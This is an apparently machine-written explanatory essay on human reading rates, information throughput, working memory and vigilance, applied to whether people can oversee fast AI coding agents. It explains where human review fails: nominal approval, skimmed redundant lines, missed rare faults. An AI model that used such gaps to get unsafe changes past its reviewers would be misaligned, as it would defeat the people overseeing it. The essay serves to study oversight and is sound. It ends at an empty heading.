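# The limits of human information processing and what they mean for overseeing AI

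## What a human overseer must do, and what limits it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person observes what an AI system does, understands it, judges it and, where needed, stops or corrects it. Governments and standards bodies rely heavily on such oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find it in American policy, the European Union's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and several international standards.

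All of these rules assume that a person can keep up with the AI system. People read a few hundred words a minute, hold only a few things in mind at once and lose concentration when they watch for long. An AI system can write thousands of words a minute, day and night. Psychologists have been timing readers since the 1890s, and their measurements are now relevant to how much of an AI system's work a person can check and what to do about the rest.

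### The four steps of oversight

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands in pursuit of a goal its user sets. Suppose customers complain that a company's website keeps logging them out, and a programmer there asks a coding agent to fix the problem. Twenty minutes later, the agent shows her a proposed change of about 600 lines across eleven files, with a button marked "approve".

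She first has to observe what the agent did, which means seeing the changed lines and ideally the commands it ran. If she reads only the agent's summary, she hasn't seen the work itself. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that this problem grows when agents run continuously, because they act while nobody is looking and may have made the decisions behind a fault long before anyone notices it.

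She then has to understand what she sees. One of the 600 lines raises the length of a login session from thirty minutes to thirty days. She can read that line in a second or two, but to understand it she has to realise that whoever steals a customer's laptop can use the account for a month. Manheim and Homewood think an overseer generally needs to know a system's inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how the whole responds to change. They argue that oversight fundamentally requires detecting failures, and that a person without this knowledge cannot do so.

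Judging the change is a separate step, because the standard for it isn't in the code. A thirty-day session may be fine for a recipe site but reckless for a bank. Finally, the overseer may have to intervene by rejecting the change, correcting the line, or halting the agent. She needs the authority to do this, a working mechanism, and enough time. If the agent is allowed to publish its own changes, the new session length may be live before she opens the file.

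The sequence resembles the American military strategist John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Manheim and Homewood complain that people who grade machines by "level of autonomy" borrow this loop but neglect orienting, where Boyd put almost all of the complexity. The known failures of human control (lost awareness of the situation, changed context, misplaced trust) mostly occur at that stage. Checking that the overseer has a screen to look at and a button to press therefore covers only the easier parts of the job.

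Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" more narrowly, for review after the fact and for policy and governance. They call it "control" when someone prevents a failure beforehand or in real time. The distinction matters to a regulator, but it matters less for a reader's limits, since the programmer has to read and understand the same 600 lines whether she does it before release or a week later.

An overseer can also approve something without examining it. Her oversight is then nominal, meaning it exists only on paper. Manheim and Homewood describe systems whose designers include a human only to meet a formal requirement, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight".

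### Bits, entropy and redundancy

Lines and words are crude units for comparing such tasks, since 599 lines may be routine and one may not be. Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a more precise unit, the bit. A bit is the information a person gains when she rules out one of two equally likely possibilities. Learning how a fair coin landed gives her one bit. Learning which of eight equally likely doors hides a prize gives her three, because it takes three halvings to reduce eight possibilities to one.

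Most possibilities in life are not equally likely. Shannon's measure for the general case is entropy, the average information per outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. For a fair coin both probabilities are 0.5, so H = −(0.5 × −1) − (0.5 × −1) = 1 bit. If a loaded coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits because it is likely, while tails carries 3.32. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits a toss. A hundred tosses of the loaded coin therefore contain about 47 bits, compared with 100 for the fair coin.

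The difference is redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted from what came before or from what she already knew. For the loaded coin it is about 53%. Written English and code both have a lot of redundancy. In English, for example, a reader can almost always predict the "u" after a "q". If 580 of the agent's 600 lines replace an old function name with a new one, the programmer can predict nearly all of them after the first few, so she can review them quickly.

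She saves that time by assuming that the pattern holds, so redundancy helps an overseer only to the extent that her expectations are correct. If the thirty-day session were among the 580 renamings, it would be the most informative line in the file, but it would be in the part she has the most reason to skim.

Entropy does not measure importance. A coin toss that decides who washes the dishes has as many bits as one that decides a lawsuit. The overseer also supplies information as well as receiving it. Her choice between "approve" and "reject" carries at most one bit, and it carries none if she approves everything regardless of its content.

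### Rate, store and attention

The complaint that people are too slow to supervise machines runs together three limits that have different causes and different remedies.

The limit on rate applies to throughput, the number of task-relevant bits per second that a person takes in or acts on. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite an estimate of about ten bits per second for all human behaviour, though they consider such figures accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

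The limit on storage comes from working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few chunks. A chunk is a group of items that memory treats as one because the group is already familiar. Suppose the second file sets the session length and the ninth decides which pages check it. The programmer can see the danger only if she has both facts in mind at once. Reading more slowly will not help if she has forgotten the second file by the time she reaches the ninth.

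An overseer's attention declines as she works. She is more likely to miss something in the fortieth change of the afternoon than in the first, even if the fortieth is no longer or harder and she reads it at the same pace.

More hours or more colleagues ease the limit on how fast people can review material. They do little for the limit on how much one person can hold in mind, because if one colleague reads the second file and another reads the ninth, someone still has to put the two together. Diagrams, notes and long familiarity with the code help with this by turning many items into few. Breaks, rotation and fewer cases are the natural remedies for limited attention. An organisation that hires extra reviewers and gives each of them a slice of the output eases the limit on speed but may make another limit worse. According to Foster, an agent's failure may result from a long run of decisions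 that are each reasonable on their own but add up to a bad result, so reviewers who each see only one of these decisions would pass all of them.

### One reader against one model

Rate is the easiest of the three to quantify. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. A much higher average is unlikely because of how the eye moves during reading. It takes in about seven letters at each stop and makes about four stops a second, which comes to 280 words a minute at six characters a word, counting the space. Brysbaert also endorses the finding that nobody reads faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

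A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a common rule of thumb is 0.75 English words to a token. For speeds, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early November 2026 at 50 to 67 tokens a second, depending on how much effort the user asks for. Taking the slowest setting, and a reader who does nothing but read for a working year of 2,000 hours:

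- The reader gets through 238 × 60 × 2,000 = 28.56 million words a year.
- The model writes 50 × 0.75 × 60 = 2,250 words a minute.
- Without a break, it writes 2,250 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 1.18 billion words a year.
- Reading that one stream takes 1.18 billion ÷ 28.56 million, or about 41 full-time readers.

The 41 is the product of two ratios. The model writes about 9.5 times as fast as the person reads, and it can run for about 4.4 times as many hours. Other models on the same leaderboard need more readers:

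| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50–67 | 2,250–3,015 | 41–55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–94 | 3,465–4,230 | 64–78 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89–99 | 4,005–4,455 | 74–82 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,145 | about 1,310 |

Celeris-1 was the fastest model on the list, though it had no intelligence score there. By late November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which listed minutes per task instead of tokens per second. Speed also depends partly on what customers will pay for. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times its standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Each row in the table covers a single stream, so a company running a hundred agents at the slowest of these rates would need about 4,100 readers.

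The figure of 41 is far too high as a count of the people a company must hire, because nobody needs to read most of the output. Agents spend much of their time waiting. Much of what they write is redundant, and software can check some of it, for example by confirming that a program still passes its tests. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model produced 54.3 million tokens in one run of the site's standard tests at the highest effort setting. At 0.75 words per token, one person would need about seventeen months of full-time reading to get through them. At the lowest setting, the model produced 10.3 million tokens on the same tests and scored 43 instead of 57. Most of the extra text is presumably reasoning, which a person who can check the answers directly may skip.

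Careful review of the whole stream, on the other hand, would take more than 41 readers. That estimate leaves out fatigue and allows no time for looking up the older code that a change affects, for thinking, or for talking to anyone. Above all, it uses a rate of 238 words a minute, which is the pace of people reading ordinary prose to follow it, while an overseer reads to catch mistakes. Some old reading tests come closer to the overseer's task. In these, students read short paragraphs and marked a word in each that did not fit. Brysbaert reports 212 words a minute on one such test with college-level text. On another, students managed 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those rates, the work would take between 46 and 76 readers. The comparison is loose, since marking the word takes time. A psychologist of the period also objected that the misfits were too hard to notice in normal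 reading, but this makes the tests more like an overseer's task, because the mistakes that matter in an agent's work are often hard to notice as well.

So the ratio could be much higher or lower, depending on what the overseer can safely leave unread and how well she must understand the rest.

### Four views and three questions

People who accept these limits still disagree about what follows from them. Some hold that human review cannot keep pace with AI, and that rules which depend on it will produce only nominal oversight. Others believe that a slow judge can accomplish a lot if someone splits the work into parts small enough for one person or one model to handle separately. A third group thinks most output can go unread, provided that rules and automatic checks direct the overseer's limited attention to the cases where it matters. Foster sees the supervision of agents at scale this way,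 since one person can follow one agent in detail but not hundreds. Still others think engineers can increase the amount of important information that reaches the overseer each second.

They disagree on three questions. Can an overseer keep an AI system on course with a few well-placed bits of information, or must she supply a steady stream? Is checking a piece of work easier than doing it when the checker is slower and perhaps less able than the system that did it? And can an overseer fill in what an AI leaves unsaid, as people do in conversation, when she cannot be sure that they share the same assumptions?

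## How fast people take in and act on information

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of all human behaviour at ten bits per second. They collected measurements made over most of a century of typists, memory champions, video-game players and laboratory volunteers, and converted them all into bits per second. This common unit lets them compare a typist with someone solving a puzzle, which words per minute would not. But the conversion involves several choices, some of which change the answer severalfold.

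### Counting the actions that matter

A researcher can measure someone's behaviour in bits by estimating how uncertain she is about what he will do in the next second. This uncertainty, called entropy, is low if he is asleep and higher if he is typing or playing tennis, because she can then predict his actions only in part. But the result also depends on how finely she records his movements. A scratch of the toe has many more possible versions when measured in microns than in centimetres, so a better camera would seem to increase the information in his behaviour.

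Zheng and Meister get around this by giving the person a task. When he copies a manuscript, it matters whether he presses "e" or "r", but it does not matter whether the keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds. The researcher counts the first difference as signal and discards the second as noise. As a formula:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions. C is the context, meaning the task and everything he has done so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains about his next action when the context is known. For a typist who makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero, because anyone with the manuscript can tell which key comes next. Mistakes raise H(A|C), which lowers the rate.

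The formula also applies to a reviewer. Suppose half of a coding agent's changes are faulty, and the programmer gives the right verdict nine times in ten on good and faulty changes alike. Each verdict has an entropy of one bit. Knowing whether a change is faulty still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her verdict, the same as for the loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Each verdict therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the quality of the change. If she guessed, her verdicts would carry no information, however quickly she gave them.

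### From a typist to a deck of cards

The basic case is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, she makes ten keystrokes a second. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits and she would reach 47.5 bits per second. English is much more predictable than that. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and from his results Zheng and Meister take a figure of about one bit per character:

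2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, since their speed drops steeply when they copy random letters. Meister put the argument more simply to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. A typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of them takes about ten bits.

Few people type that fast. The New York Times (2024) reported that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4.3 bits per second by the same calculation. Most of the other cases also involve champions or well-practised subjects, so ten bits per second is closer to people's best performance than to their usual rate.

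Zheng and Meister use blindfolded cube solving to test whether a typist's fingers limit her speed, because the sport separates looking from moving. The competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 on inspection. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Cubers spend about as long looking as turning, whereas they would spend far longer turning if their hands were the bottleneck.

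Cherry also had to memorise what he saw, which might have slowed him down. Memory contests help to check this, because contestants have to hold the material for much longer:

- In Speed Cards, a contestant looks through a shuffled deck for as long as she likes and starts recalling its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52!, or about 2²²⁶, possible orders. The 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds, which is 226 ÷ 12.74 = 17.7 bits per second.
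- In 5 Minute Binary, contestants study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then write them down from memory. The record is 1,467 correct digits, or 1,467 ÷ 300 = 4.9 bits per second.

The card champion took in information faster than Cherry did, despite having to remember it for far longer, so the need to store information does not explain the low rate. The binary result is also the cleanest of these derivations, because each random digit is worth exactly one bit and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how predictable English is.

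### The laws of Hick and Fitts

Psychologists had reached similar figures in the 1950s. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick sat people in front of two to ten lamps that lit up in random order and had them press the matching key as fast as they could. The more lamps there were, the longer they took, but the time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article that compares human limits with those of machines, describes the law in terms of entropy: the time to make a choice rises linearly with the entropy of the alternatives. In its usual form:

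T = a + b × H, where H = log₂ n for n equally likely choices

Here a is the time a person needs regardless of the number of choices, such as the time to move a finger, and b is the extra time per bit. Ray Hyman, an American psychologist, repeated the experiment in 1953, measuring the choices in bits, and found a constant rate of about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. Eight lamps carry three bits and two lamps carry one, so a person should take about 0.4 seconds longer to respond with eight. Later experiments with other designs gave rates from a few bits per second to ten.

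Paul Fitts, another American psychologist, studied movement in 1954. His subjects moved their forearms rapidly between small target areas. A target is harder to hit if it is far away or narrow, and Fitts expressed that difficulty in bits:

difficulty = log₂(2D/W), and movement time = a + b × difficulty

D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A button 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Fitts's index of performance is the difficulty divided by the movement time, so someone who reaches that button in 0.4 seconds scores 10 bits per second. His practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of about twenty seconds on all four tasks. Designers still use the law to analyse user interfaces, and according to *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011), it was one of the main reasons for the adoption of the computer mouse.

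Neither law much constrains someone who approves an AI system's work. Choosing between "approve" and "reject" is a one-bit choice, and the button is large and close to the pointer. The programmer spends nearly all her time deciding which button to press, and then needs about a second at most to press it.

### Why the estimates run from 5 to 50

Zheng and Meister give about ten bits per second as the common result, but the rates they list vary tenfold. The third column below gives any evidence that the information was actually transmitted.

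| Activity | Bits per second | Evidence that it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | digits recalled correctly |
| Choosing a key when a lamp lights | about 5 | correct key |
| Tetris | about 7 | pieces placed |
| Typing English | 10 | clean copy |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | 10 | orders given in play |
| Moving between targets | 10–12 | targets hit |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | cube solved |
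| Listening to English | about 13 | none; a comfortable narration speed |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | order recalled correctly |
| Reading English | 28–45 | none; letters per stop of the eye |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | none; syllables spoken |
| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | objects named |

They consider their rougher estimates reliable to within a factor of two. For an estimate of ten, that means a range of 5 to 20, which is also the range Scientific American reported for their work. The rates for reading, speech and recognizing drawings fall outside this range.

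The speech figure comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which found that languages convey about 39 bits of information per second even though people speak some much faster than others. The researchers multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables per second. The languages range from 5 bits per syllable (a choice among 32) to 8 (a choice among 256), according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. To reach 39 bits per second, speakers need 7.8 syllables per second at the low end of that range and 4.9 at the high end.

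In the same list, a person listening to English narration at 160 words a minute takes in only 13 bits per second, a third of the 39 for speaking. Narrators do speak slowly, but much of the gap comes from how the two figures treat redundancy, so listeners probably aren't missing two-thirds of what speakers tell them. The 13 uses Shannon's figure of one bit per character, which is roughly the uncertainty left for someone who has followed the text so far and uses everything she knows about English. The 39 still includes much of the redundancy of speech, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, so the true rate for speaking must be lower.

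Reading shows how much this matters, because the activity can stay the same while the assumption changes. Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute is 19.8 characters a second, at five characters a word:

| What the reader can use to predict the next character | Bits per character | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (27 equally likely symbols) | 4.75 | 94 |
| The text so far, as in Shannon's experiment | 1 | 20 |
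| The text so far and close knowledge of the subject (an invented case) | 0.5 | 10 |

The eyes move at the same speed in all three rows. The expert in the last row probably understands the text best, yet she takes in the fewest bits because so little of it is new to her. The bit rate for reading therefore depends on both the reader and the text, and a low rate does not indicate poor reading.

Counted the same way as typing, ordinary reading runs at about 20 bits per second, or 24 with the spaces between words included. Zheng and Meister get 28 to 45 bits per second from eye movements. The eye covers seven to nine letters at each stop, and each stop lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds, so they divide 7 letters by 0.25 seconds and 9 letters by 0.2 seconds. At five letters a word, that is 336 to 540 words a minute, which hardly anyone reaches in Brysbaert's 190 studies. The method presumably overestimates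 reading speed because it allows no time for going back over a sentence.

The figure for drawings has a similar weakness. In a 1956 study, fifty people saw frames of sixteen line drawings for half a second. Everyone could name at least one object, most could name two, and one person named three. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about ten bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. This calculation divides by the time the picture was visible, but viewers could keep working out what they had seen after it disappeared. The Tetris figure of 7 bits per second, by contrast, looks too low. Zheng and Meister count 4 × 9 = 36 ways to place a piece, or 5.2 bits, and three to four pieces a second, which makes 16 to 21 bits per second.

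With these adjustments, when people have to show that they took information in by acting on it correctly, and keep this up for more than a moment, the range narrows to roughly 5 to 20 bits per second. Rival estimates are also in the tens. Xie and Alanwar list 52 bits per second for cognition, 35 for speech and 18 for text.

An overseer's reading speed is one of the entries that lack proof. A programmer's eyes can pass over 20 bits of code a second, but this doesn't show how much of the code she took in.

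### What happens when people read faster

Skimming may not help. Zheng and Meister note that a speed reader can triple the usual rate to about 700 words a minute, or almost 60 characters a second, but understands less of the text. After subtracting the errors, they put the rate considerably below 60 bits per second. If a skimmer takes in only a third of the content, for instance, her rate is back to about 19 bits per second, the same as at normal reading speed.

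Skimming works well for many purposes. Someone who skims a newspaper wants the gist, and she is likely to catch it because writers tend to repeat it. But an overseer is often looking for something that appears only once, such as a line that doesn't fit the rest.

There is also little evidence that any reviewer could absorb a page at a glance. Zheng and Meister found only weak evidence for photographic memory, and point out that people who had it would win every memory contest. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly drew 1,000 buildings after a 45-minute flight, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in only about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second. The only scientific report of a much higher rate, about 100 bits per second, is a 1970 report on one person, and nobody has published a confirmation.

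### The senses and the muscles

All these rates are tiny compared with what reaches the eye. The signal from a cone, one of the eye's cells for daylight vision, has a range of about 100 millivolts, has about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. Zheng and Meister calculate from this that a cone can transmit about 270 bits per second. For six million cones, they get about 1.6 billion bits per second, which they round to 10⁹. That is 10⁸ times the ten bits per second of human behaviour, so a person acts on one of every hundred million bits that arrive.

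The ratio depends on where one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and at 50 impulses a second and two bits per impulse it can carry 100 million bits per second, which cuts the ratio to 10 million. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the human retina, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. That would make the ratio one million. The figures for the cones and the nerve are capacities, which the eye reaches only under ideal conditions. Even the smallest of these ratios is enormous, and Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation for the gap.

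People do not notice how much information they discard. Their vision gets much coarser a few degrees from the centre of gaze, yet the whole scene feels sharp because they find detail wherever they look. Psychologists call this impression subjective inflation, and it is a hazard for anyone who reviews work on a screen. A programmer who has scrolled through eleven files may feel that she has seen them all when she has taken in only part of them.

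The most serious objection to the figure of ten bits per second comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argued in a published comment that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of the comment, this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that if one included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate".

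Other researchers had made similar points. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* argues that experiments in Fitts's tradition systematically underestimate the capacity of a body with 640 muscles and at least 200 joints. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, attributes much of the complexity of behaviour to the structure of the body, lower-level neural control and sensory feedback. It also cautions that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies on tasks with a fixed interface.

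The objection exposes a real weakness in the method, because whether a small ankle correction counts as signal or noise depends on the task the researcher has chosen. The correction is irrelevant to a typist but matters a great deal to someone crossing a rocky slope, where the correct action may involve dozens of muscles at once. "All human behaviour" is therefore too broad a description of what Zheng and Meister measured.

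It does not help an overseer much, however, because she works by reading, comparing and deciding. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, and he told The New York Times that he finds the argument for it "pretty airtight". An experienced programmer may well sense that a line looks wrong before she can explain why, and much of that recognition is probably unconscious, but she still has to look at the line first.

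### What the rate means for an overseer

Measuring in bits instead of words adds little to the comparison between a reader and a language model. The slowest model is about 9.5 times as fast as the reader in either unit, because the same redundancy applies to both. Bits are more useful for comparing the amount of information an overseer reads with the amount in her decisions.

Ten bits per second is a limit on deliberate choices. In one second a person can select one action out of about a thousand, and in an uninterrupted eight-hour day she could make choices worth 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. The rate is a hard constraint if she has to respond to a machine as it acts. Zheng and Meister note that robots are allowed to play StarCraft against people in tournaments only if they are slowed to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. An overseer who can pause the system or review its work afterwards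 has more time for each choice, though the work may pile up while she reads.

The limit does not determine how many bits a sound judgement needs. Suppose each of the programmer's 600 changed lines has 40 characters. That makes 24,000 characters, which carry about 24,000 bits if code is as predictable as English and take twenty minutes to read. Her verdict carries at most one bit. Pointing out the one faulty line means picking one of 600, which takes log₂ 600 = 9.2 bits and about a second, so almost all her time goes to finding it. If she already knows that the session length is the only setting that could do harm, and that it has eight plausible values, she needs three bits from the file and can leave the rest unread.

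## Working memory, divided attention and vigilance

An overseer with plenty of time to read can still miss a fault, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once and are poor at watching for rare events. Psychologists measured most of these limits decades before anyone had to review an AI system's work. More recently, experimenters have tested people who check an AI's answers.

### From seven items to four

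*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes three different limits of about seven, and Miller suspected that their agreement was a coincidence. People usually cite the paper for the simpler claim that the mind holds about seven things.

In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They rarely confused four tones but often confused five or more. However large the set, their answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to telling six tones apart. Judgements of loudness, saltiness and the size of squares gave similar results, and the average across all such scales was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. An overseer who rates the risk of an AI's actions from 1 to 100 therefore probably conveys little more than she would on a seven-point scale. She might convey more by giving rough ratings of several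 features of each action, since listeners who rated tones on six features at once reached 7.2 bits, or about 150 categories.

The other two sevens concern counting and memory. People who saw a pattern of dots for a fifth of a second could count up to five or six without error, and they could repeat back about seven digits. Miller wanted to know whether this memory span was also a limit on bits. If it was, the span for one kind of material should predict the span for others:

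- A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven of them carry about 23 bits.
- A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so people should recall two or three words.
- A binary digit carries one bit, so people should recall 23 of them.

In one test of memory span, people recalled about five words, which came to 50 bits, or about nine binary digits, which came to nine bits. The number of items changed much less than the number of bits, so Miller concluded that memory span is limited by the number of chunks rather than bits.

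People can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. Few people could repeat 101000100111001110 after hearing it once. Someone who knows a code that turns each group of three binary digits into one ordinary digit has to remember only 504716. The psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in codes of this kind until he could repeat 40 binary digits in a row.

Seven is too high an estimate for the capacity of working memory itself. People who are given a list of digits have time to group them and repeat them silently, which raises the number they recall. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gathered experiments that prevent this, for example by showing too many items at once to rehearse or by making people repeat an irrelevant word aloud. In these conditions, people hold three to five chunks, about four on average. The size of the chunks seems to matter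 little. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, describe experiments in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or word pairs they had learned beforehand.

The lower figure is probably the better guide for code review, because a programmer reading the ninth file can hardly keep repeating to herself what was in the second.

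Not everyone accepts that working memory holds a fixed number of items. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that memories fade with time instead of running out of space. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports large differences between materials. People recall about eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. These disputes concern what the store is and how to measure it, but on any of the rival estimates, a reviewer could not keep eleven unfamiliar files in mind.

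### What chess masters remember

A reviewer who knows a codebase well copes better than a newcomer, and the best evidence for why comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, although they did not consider more moves or look further ahead than weaker players.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then reconstructed it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master had therefore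 done better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, such as a chain of pawns or a king behind its usual defences, and not because his memory was better in general. Over 75% of his chunks belonged to three types.

Chase and Simon's chess master recalled larger chunks than the weaker players, as they had expected, but he also recalled more of them, at 7.7 per position against 5.7 for the club player and 5.3 for the beginner. They had expected the number to be the same. Their method may have inflated the count, because they treated any pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the start of a new chunk. A hand can hold only four or five pieces, so a player who paused to pick up more could seem to have started a new chunk. Gobet and Clarkson (2004), in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested twelve players with both real pieces and a computer display. Players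 mostly recalled no more than three chunks, and on the computer the masters' chunks contained up to 15 pieces. On this evidence, experts hold larger chunks rather than more of them, and even an estimate of four chunks may be too high.

Later work also qualified the result for random boards. A 1996 meta-analysis, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, found a slight but robust advantage for experts, apparently because a few familiar groups of pieces survive the shuffling by chance.

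Expertise can also mislead, because experts may fill gaps in memory with what is typical. After placing the pieces they remembered, Chase and Simon's chess players seemed to work out where the rest ought to be, the master most of all. According to de Groot, a player can get more than 44% of a position right just by setting out a typical one. A programmer who has seen a hundred login systems may likewise "remember" a thirty-minute session because login systems usually have one.

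### Decisions queue

People can hold several facts in mind, but they seem able to make only one decision at a time. The evidence comes from experiments in which people do two simple tasks in quick succession, such as saying whether a tone is high or low and then pressing a key to identify a letter. The closer together the tone and the letter are, the longer people take to respond to the letter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

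The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving, choosing and acting, and holds that people can choose for only one task at a time. Suppose these stages take 100, 150 and 100 milliseconds, and the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone:

- The person perceives the tone by 100 milliseconds and finishes choosing her response to it at 250.
- She perceives the letter by 150 milliseconds, but cannot start choosing a key until 250.
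- She finishes choosing at 400 and presses the key at 500.

The participant took 450 milliseconds to respond to the letter instead of the usual 350. The delay occurs even when she hears one signal and sees the other, and when she speaks one response and presses a key for the other, so her senses and muscles are not the cause.

A cleverer test makes the letter faint, so that she needs another 50 milliseconds to perceive it. This slows her response when the letter appears alone, but adds almost no delay when it comes right after a tone, because she would have spent those 50 milliseconds waiting anyway. The explanation predicts this result, which is hard to account for if people slow down at everything when they are busy.

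The psychologists David Meyer and David Kieras dispute that the queue is built into the brain. They think people choose to schedule their decisions this way, often because the experimenter has told them to respond to the tone first. Either way, the delay is a fraction of a second, which is trivial in a twenty-minute review. It matters more to someone who must stop a machine within a second or two while already dealing with another alarm.

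### Watching for rare faults

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch for submarines before they began to miss them. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which he published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. The watcher had to press a key whenever the pointer took a double step, which happened only twelve times in half an hour, or about once in every 150 steps.

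Watchers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each of the next three, so most of the decline came early. Researchers have reproduced this vigilance decrement many times, but they disagree about its cause. Some blame boredom, while others note that watchers find the task stressful and tiring. Part of the decline may also occur because watchers learn that signals are rare and want more evidence before they report one. Work by Raja Parasuraman in the 1970s suggests that the ability to tell signals from other events declines mainly when events come quickly and watchers must compare each one with something held in memory. Both conditions apply to a person who checks a fast stream of AI output against a standard she keeps in her head.

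An overseer can tire from having too much work or too little. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth distinguishes the burden of verifying a large volume of output from the loss of vigilance when hardly anything needs attention. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue. Such a survey cannot establish that the oversight caused the fatigue.

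People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up looking sooner when tools were rarer.

Other researchers suspected that people who had pressed "no" dozens of times were pressing it again out of habit, and showed that the effect largely disappeared if people could take back their last answer. But Wolfe's group found that it persisted with more realistic luggage. It also affects professionals. In a 2013 study, radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer. When the researchers slipped the same cases into the radiologists' ordinary work, where fewer than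 one in a hundred cases had cancer, the radiologists missed 30%.

If Wolfe's percentages held for code review, the benefit of a reviewer would shrink as the agent improved:

| Faulty changes in 1,000 | Share missed | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The company is still much safer with the better agent, since only three faults get through. But the reviewer now reads 1,000 changes to catch seven faults, and she misses a larger share of the faults the agent makes.

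### Accepting the machine's answer

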